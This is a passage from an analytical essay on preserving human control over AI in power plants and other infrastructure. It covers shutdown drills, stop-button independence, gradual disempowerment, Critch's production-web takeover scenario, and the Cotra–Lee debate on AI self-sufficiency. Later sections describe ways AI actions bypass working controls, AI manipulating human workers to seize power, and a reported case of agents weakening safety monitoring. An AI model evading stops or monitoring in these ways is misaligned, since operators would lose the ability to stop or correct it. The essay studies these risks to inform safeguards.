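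A demanding test would be to run a plant for 72 hours without AI. That is nine eight-hour shifts, so the test would involve several crews, and they would get tired. Operators at the ENEOS column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, so they would have to make around 288 rounds of adjustments. ENEOS could compare the steam use and butadiene purity with its records from before the AI. If the results were much worse, the operators might have lost some of their skill.

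The test has to remove everything the AI provides. Without it, operators may still have their usual screens and alarms but lose forecasts, suggested settings and the filter that hides unimportant alarms. A dispatcher in Shenzhen would face about 750 alarms a day again, and newer staff might never have seen that many.

Before the test, the company should decide what would make it switch the AI off in a real emergency and who could give the order. Possible triggers include faulty sensors, valves that swing back and forth after the AI's changes, or a suspected cyberattack. Operators also need permission to act when something seems wrong but no trigger applies. The auditor can measure the crew's manual skill, and also record how many extra people manual operation requires and what share of the operators have ever run the plant without the AI.

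Switching the AI back on is also part of the test. At first it should only make recommendations, so that operators can compare them with their own decisions. After a real failure, the company should find the cause before giving the AI control again.

### Checking that the stop is independent

A stop button may rely on the same equipment as the system it is meant to stop. Suppose an operator uses an on-screen button to stop an AI-controlled pump. The click travels through a server that also carries the AI's commands, and the operator has to log in through the company's main network. If the server freezes, the button does nothing and the pump keeps running at its last setting.

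An auditor can look for these weaknesses by listing everything the stop needs, including power, networks, passwords, sensors and software. With the pump in a safe condition, staff then disable each one in turn and try the button. Norway's offshore rules require a control centre's emergency button to work without programmable equipment, so a button that meets them would pass most of these tests.

The auditor also has to check what the button stops, because closing the AI's window may leave it running on another computer. After a stop, the auditor could send a harmless test command from the AI's account and confirm that the pump ignores it. The company's own staff should be able to stop the AI and run this test without calling the vendor, who may be off duty or dealing with the same failure at other sites.

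### Objections to these tests

To estimate the cost of regular testing, suppose a control room has five crews of four, and each operator spends two days a year on a simulator. At $600 per operator per day, that costs $24,000. A 72-hour run without AI might need four extra operators on each of six 12-hour shifts, at $900 each, or $21,600. If the AI saves $10,000 a day, the company also loses $30,000 of savings during the run. The total is $75,600, or about 2% of the $3.65 million the AI saves in a year. This does not include the simulator itself, which could cost far more.

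A smaller utility with the same staff, whose AI saves only $200 a day, would spend $46,200, nearly two-thirds of its annual savings. Requiring the same tests everywhere would therefore discourage some harmless uses of AI. EPRI judges AI by its use, autonomy and possible consequences, which suggests a compromise. AI that drafts maintenance reports might need no drills, while AI that moves valves would need all of them. A company that cannot afford to test AI that controls something dangerous probably should not use AI there.

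Drills can also cause accidents. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which staff had disabled some of its protection. A crew that has not run a plant by hand for years could damage it during a drill. Companies can reduce this risk by starting on a simulator, then testing one unit at a time when demand is low. The protection system should stay on, and everyone should know in advance what would end the test. A company that considers even this too dangerous has learned that its manual fallback would also be dangerous in an emergency.

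Simulators can't replace every live test, because they don't contain the plant's actual wiring or worn valves. Staff can test the physical stop during a planned maintenance shutdown, when a mistake would do less harm. Spain's black-start stations passed tests that were too easy, so live tests should be as realistic as the company can safely make them.

The hardest problem to solve is that companies can comply only on paper. A company that chooses the date of a drill can put its best crew on duty and let them rehearse. If it also chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. A regulator can get a more accurate picture by choosing the date and the crew itself, or by sending its own inspectors, as Norway's offshore regulator did at Aker BP.

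Harsh penalties for failing a drill could lead companies to design easier drills and staff to hide mistakes. Mushkani recommends reviewing incidents without blaming individuals, and publishing the results. A regulator could forgive a failed drill but penalise a company that does not fix the cause or holds no drills.

New York could start by adding a few details to its twice-yearly reports. For each AI system that can operate equipment, utilities could state when staff last switched it off in a drill, how long that took and how much time they would have had in a real emergency. Utilities would have to leave these entries blank for any system they had never switched off in a drill.

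## Will intervention points erode or be bypassed?

An intervention point erodes when it weakens or disappears because the people who used it have left, forgotten how to use it or lost their authority. It is bypassed when the control still exists, and may work perfectly, but actions don't pass through it. A drill can show whether a crew can stop an AI system this year, but not whether the company will still employ that crew in ten years or whether the AI's commands will still pass through equipment that the crew can switch off.

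A pump's stop control has eroded if the operator no longer knows how to use it, and the company can restore it by training or hiring people. Commands from another computer bypass the control if they keep the pump running after the operator presses the right button. More training won't help in that case until somebody finds and closes the other route.

### The argument for gradual erosion

In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society little by little as AI takes over their work. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the idea and criticises it. The argument has five premises:

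1. AI becomes more capable than human experts in many connected fields.
2. Competition rewards organisations that replace people. A company that keeps slower or more expensive staff loses business to one that does not.
3. Institutions stop depending on people. Companies have needed workers and governments have needed taxpayers, which gave both a reason to consider what people wanted.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. People who earn less have less political influence, and AI-generated culture may persuade them to hand over more decisions.
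5. No single decision takes people's influence away, so there is no obvious moment to object, and the change becomes very hard to reverse.

Human control can erode even if no AI seeks power and no manager wants to end that control. For example, a refinery with ten operators on each shift might cut one operator per shift each year as its AI improves. Each year, a safety review would compare the new crew with the previous one and find little difference. After eight years, two operators would be left on each shift, and no review would have compared a crew of two with the original crew of ten.

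The premise about competition depends heavily on who pays for accidents. A company has a financial reason to keep a human check if:

yearly cost of the check < reduction in the yearly chance of an accident × loss the company would bear

Suppose a plant's operators cost $2 million a year and reduce the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.4%. They save $3 million a year on average, so a company that would bear the whole loss should keep them. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing $200 million, the operators save it only $1.2 million a year, so it has a reason to cut them even though everyone else would be worse off. Compulsory insurance for the full $500 million would correct this, because an insurer would charge about $3 million a year more for a plant without operators.

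The same calculation can justify removing people. If better AI means that the operators only reduce the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, they save $500,000 a year but cost $2 million. This may only mean that the plant has become safer. But no insurer charges a company for its small contribution to society's loss of influence, so liability protects people better from accidents than from gradual disempowerment.

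Contracts and regulation can also keep people in place when competition would otherwise remove them. US dockworkers have such a contract until 2030, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still requires someone who can shut down a reactor. These protections can also be removed, as when Montana legislators dropped an off-switch requirement from a bill before it became law.

### Would people resist?

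Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, and they can act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make it fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs may fight it before it can do them. Jedlička therefore expects more branches and reversals than the scenarios allow.

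The dockworkers' strike supports this view because the union acted well before machines could do all of its members' work. But opposition can also fail. Jedlička's own list of social mechanisms includes lock-in, which makes a technology hard to remove once people have organised their lives around it. The critique gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflicts that interrupted it.

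Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that competition matters and that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people productive. But to Davidson, the paths to disempowerment still seem to rely on misaligned AI, meaning AI that does not pursue what people intend, and AI that actively seeks power is a much greater worry. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, arguing that people would voluntarily hand over more and more power even if every AI served its user and developer faithfully, and that this will happen unless something more dramatic goes wrong first.

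Much of the disagreement is about whether people can keep their influence without working. People may have plenty of money if AI invests their savings faithfully, but those who live entirely on investments depend on the state to protect their property, while someone with a job can recover from losing their savings. Plant operators also need someone else who can run the plant, because even an AI that obeys every instruction can break down.

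### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario that begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions and ends with a "production web", a network of automated companies that can operate without anyone outside it. Critch does not list intervention points, but the scenario implies that people lose at least one at each step.

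| Step | What happens | What people can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Software advises managers, then directs staff by itself | Approve or supervise everyday decisions |
| Competition | Companies that automate less fall behind | Refuse the software without losing business |
| Supply | Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with one another | Stop a company by withholding supplies |
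| Labour | Software and robots replace engineers and other workers | Redesign or repair equipment, run it by hand, or strike |
| Money | The companies stop using banks and switch to digital currencies | Block payments or follow them in an audit |
| Oversight | Regulators and boards can't tell whether the companies serve people, and cheap goods make harm hard to prove in court | Enforce limits or win damages |
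| Physical control | Sites are widespread, well defended and essential to daily life | Shut the sites down |

By the end, the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and other resources that people need to survive.

Automating on-site labour removes more intervention points than any other step. Until then, workers can stop a machine or refuse to install a part. Once they are replaced, people also lose the ability to change the design, because the engineering software upgrades the management software. Intervention then depends on banks, boards, regulators and courts, which act slowly and from outside.

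Critch varies the order in which jobs are automated to show that it makes little difference. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, so people lose the ability to redesign the system while they still supervise it. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find they could not carry it out without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

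The fastest version takes one to two years. Automated organisations build free houses, first with human carpenters and then with robots, and most people are delighted. Governments respond slowly because the organisations seem to be doing good. This partly answers Jedlička, since resistance may come too late if the benefits arrive before the harm.

Critch calls the common pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Similarly, if a single automated company were stopped, its competitors would still have the same reasons to automate. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure across an industry as well as making individual AI systems safer. He notes that companies have sometimes competed to raise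 safety standards.

The story assumes that much of the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient. One reader pointed out in a review of the essay that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may object. Port employers on the US East and Gulf coasts, for example, accepted limits on cranes that they wanted to automate. The story also assumes that companies stop serving their owners. A fully automated company could still pay its shareholders and obey them. In Critch's account it stops doing so because its real goals lie in models that companies trained during the early boom and that nobody fully understands.

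### Giving up a step and keeping control

People should hand some steps over to automation. Operators made the Three Mile Island accident worse, and automatic equipment could switch shunt reactors faster than Spain's grid operators could. Counting every lost human step as erosion would make improvements like automatic switching look like failures.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. For example, a town can have clean water at a steady pressure without anyone moving the valves by hand. Control then passes to the engineers who design the system, choose its limits and decide when to replace it.

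Whether this works depends on how well those engineers understand the limits. Suppose they set the minimum water level in a water tower at 2 metres, and five years later the AI proposes lowering it to 1.5 metres to save electricity. An engineer who can calculate how long the remaining water would last if a pump failed can decide independently whether to accept the change. If the engineer just asks the same AI whether 1.5 metres is safe, the AI has in effect set its own limit.

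Deskilling could spread from control room operators to designers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who learn a job with AI agents may never develop the expertise to take over when the automation fails.

### While AI still needs people

The production web depends on robots that can build and repair almost anything. Until such robots exist, AI needs people to run power stations, replace broken parts and make chips, so anyone who can refuse this work has some leverage.

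In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed a way to define when AI systems would no longer depend on people. Cotra describes a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to maintain its buildings and electricity supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch them into chips. It would also have to build the robots that do all this, and find substitutes when materials ran short. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

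Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects AI to take far longer to become self-sufficient. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he and Cotra debate why their forecasts differ. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at under 10%, gives a median estimate of 50 years, and sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

#### Robots and repairs

Cotra suspects that robots are held back mainly by their software, which is improving fast. Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands, and thinks that durability and repair costs matter at least as much. The effect of durability is easy to calculate. Once production is steady:

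working robots = robots made per year × average working life in years

A company that makes 10 million robots a year can keep 100 million in service if each lasts ten years, but only about 190,000 if each lasts a week.

Production could grow quickly. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots in one year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 100 million in a little over 13 years, or in about nine if they tripled it. Lee allows 10 to 20 years from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. So the two forecasts differ partly over whether today's robots are good enough to count as the start of that growth.

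#### The work that is hardest to automate

Some of the knowledge needed to run factories isn't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. Restarting the factories might take decades, because the thousands of workers who knew which settings prevent which faults would be gone. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by experimenting.

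Lee also expects people to keep the last 1% of many jobs. A robot bolted to the floor may do nearly all the work while a person brings it parts and fixes it, and this arrangement is often cheaper than buying a humanoid robot. These small tasks are scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces, so a few thousand people in one place could not do them all.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. If the number were 20 million and automation removed 99% of the labour per unit of output, 200,000 people could produce the same amount. If output then grew tenfold, it would take 2 million. AI companies could therefore still need a very large workforce even after automation removed most of the labour per unit of output.

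#### An industrial explosion

Dependence could end sooner if AI and robots built robots and factories that then built still more. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, call this an industrial explosion and divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers; in the second, machines reproduce themselves without human labour; and in the third, they manufacture objects with atomic precision.

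The first phase would still need people to do physical work, but it might leave them with little control. Cotra and Lee discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions from AI. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, and hopes that people would refuse. A worker told to replace a circuit board could refuse, but might not know whether the board ran a fan or the emergency stop, and so might not know when refusing mattered.

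AI direction could also raise output more than expected. A comment on Hadshar and Davidson's *The Industrial Explosion* relays David Manheim's objection that its estimate assumes too little variation between workers. If AI could make every worker as productive as the best, output would double where the best are twice as productive as the average, and rise tenfold where they are ten times as productive. It is uncertain how much of that advantage an earpiece could pass on, since some of it comes from practice and physical skill.

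People would lose the most leverage at the end of the first phase, because machines could then reproduce without workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Davidson and MacAskill discuss an argument that industry could double in size every week, and the natural resources that would limit this growth. The US dockworkers' procedure for new technology takes about 30 weeks. Thirty doublings would multiply output by about a billion, so shortages of materials or energy would stop the growth long before then. But even a few weekly doublings would outpace such negotiations.

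#### Reasons to expect slower change

Experience with robots partly supports Lee's caution. Six years before the debate, Lee visited the company Starship and thought its simple delivery robots would soon be everywhere. The company grew, but the robots are still far from universal, probably because of repairs, human labour and thin profits. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) forecasts that the pace of progress will depend on good training data and on combining AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

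Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. Companies there want to automate their own work and can buy or build the parts of the supply chain that move too slowly. This argument is more persuasive for a chip designer than for a power grid, because a grid has to serve everyone and a failed experiment can black out a country.

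#### Does being needed give people control?

People can be necessary to a system without controlling it. Cotra warns that while AI still relies on people for important physical tasks, it might take over the world by manipulating or coercing them. In the debate, Cotra adds that this becomes easier once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a small group of willing helpers might be enough.

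Workers may also hesitate to refuse work when doing so would harm other people. Technicians could stop repairing the power lines to a data centre, but they would be reluctant to if the same lines supplied a hospital. Workers have the most leverage when they can cut off the AI without cutting off other users, and when nobody can quickly replace them.

### Ways around a working control

Intervention points can be bypassed even if AI isn't self-sufficient. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure and identified several ways actions can avoid a control that people still have.

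Thapa and colleagues use the term "speed-oversight gap" for AI's ability to act faster than people can approve its actions. Suppose an AI system changes a plant's settings 20 times a minute and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to check each change. After ten minutes, 180 changes have gone through unchecked. The company could slow the system to two changes a minute, but then the supervisor would have no time for anything else. A more practical rule would let the AI make small, reversible changes on its own but require approval for large ones.

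A check can be bypassed through a channel it does not cover. A control room may require approval for every switching order but not for the forecasts that its automatic equipment uses. Thapa and colleagues describe a possible chain in which a corrupted forecast causes wrong instructions to power stations, which lead protective relays to trip and cut off several systems. If those instructions are automatic, the operator is never asked to approve them. Employees can also create such a channel by accident. A technician who asks a public chatbot how to fix a fault and follows its answer has bypassed the company's checks on AI.

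This problem is wider when companies share a vendor's software, because each company can switch off its own copy but can't stop a compromised update at its source.

**An intruder** who breaks into a network can send commands straight to the equipment, as the attackers in Poland did. Thapa and colleagues found that AI lowers the skill and time needed for some attacks, though attackers still need to understand the particular plant. In sources published up to January 2026, they found stronger evidence of AI helping with parts of attacks than of AI compromising infrastructure by itself.

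An AI agent that can use many tools may reach its goal in a way its owner never considered. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its AI agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases. At an industrial site, an agent should be unable to change the equipment that monitors or stops it, whatever its instructions allow.

Companies can narrow these routes by limiting what AI can access and keeping a way to undo its changes. They could also use faster automatic defences, but Thapa and colleagues warn that AI protection systems could amplify a disturbance if several reacted to one another, much as the conventional relays did in Spain.

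The evidence about AI is uneven. Thapa and colleagues linked 157 of their sources to new attack and defence capabilities, 40 to loss of control and only 23 to failures that spread between systems. These figures count publications, not accidents. The blackout and the Polish attack are firmer evidence that people can have authority over equipment and still be unable to control it, although neither involved an AI system that evaded its operators' control.

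Erosion and bypass can also make each other worse. Operators who no longer routinely check a plant are less likely to notice commands from an unfamiliar source, and if a control no longer affects what happens, managers have little reason to pay someone to staff it. Erosion is usually slow, so a yearly drill may catch it, but a new connection or permission can create a bypass in an afternoon. Companies should check for new ways around their controls whenever they change what an AI system can access.

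### What would count as evidence

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People must permanently lose the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a limited loss of control are not enough. Cutting a plant's operators from 100 to 5 doesn't meet the standard if those five can change the plant's limits and stop it.

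| Question | Evidence that control is being lost | Evidence that people are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Does competition remove useful checks? | Companies drop checks that were preventing accidents, and competitors that keep them lose business | Insurance, regulation or contracts preserve those checks for years |
| Has control moved to design? | Engineers approve nearly every limit that AI proposes and can't explain it | Engineers set limits against the AI's advice, and tests confirm that the plant obeys them |
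| Can people reverse the change? | Owners want to remove an AI system but cannot keep the service running without it | Owners remove or replace one and the service continues |
| Is physical dependence ending? | AI industries need fewer people even as output grows, including for mining and repairs | Output grows but people remain essential for repairs and unusual tasks |
| Is bypass becoming common? | Investigators repeatedly find working controls that commands or agents avoided | Realistic attacks and stop tests find few ways around the controls |

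A single case would not settle most of these questions. The dockworkers' contract is evidence against a rapid loss of control, but ports could still automate after 2030. If a factory had to close when its AI failed, that would show that one company depended on AI, but a competitor might still be able to supply the factory's customers.

Cotra and Lee agree on several things to watch, including the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands. Lee would also watch what the robots cost and how easily people can repair them, and would take a rapid rise in their numbers, even if they were mediocre, as a sign that Lee had been too cautious. Cotra would push back the forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. It has not stagnated in 2026. Factory robots have become noticeably more reliable, but most published results cover loading, sorting and assembly rather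 than the repairs that keep a plant running.

The number of humanoid robots may be a misleading measure of how much factories still need people. *Toward deep automation* argues that machines could make more machines without many humanoids replacing workers on the factory floor. If robotics made strong progress but there were still few humanoids, Lee would see that as a sign that people were still essential. It could also mean that engineers had redesigned factories so that nobody needed to carry parts.

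Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain behind AI, count how many people it needs and repeat the count over time. The map should also record how long it would take to replace them. A thousand specialists who take ten years to train could have more leverage than a million workers whom companies can replace in a day.
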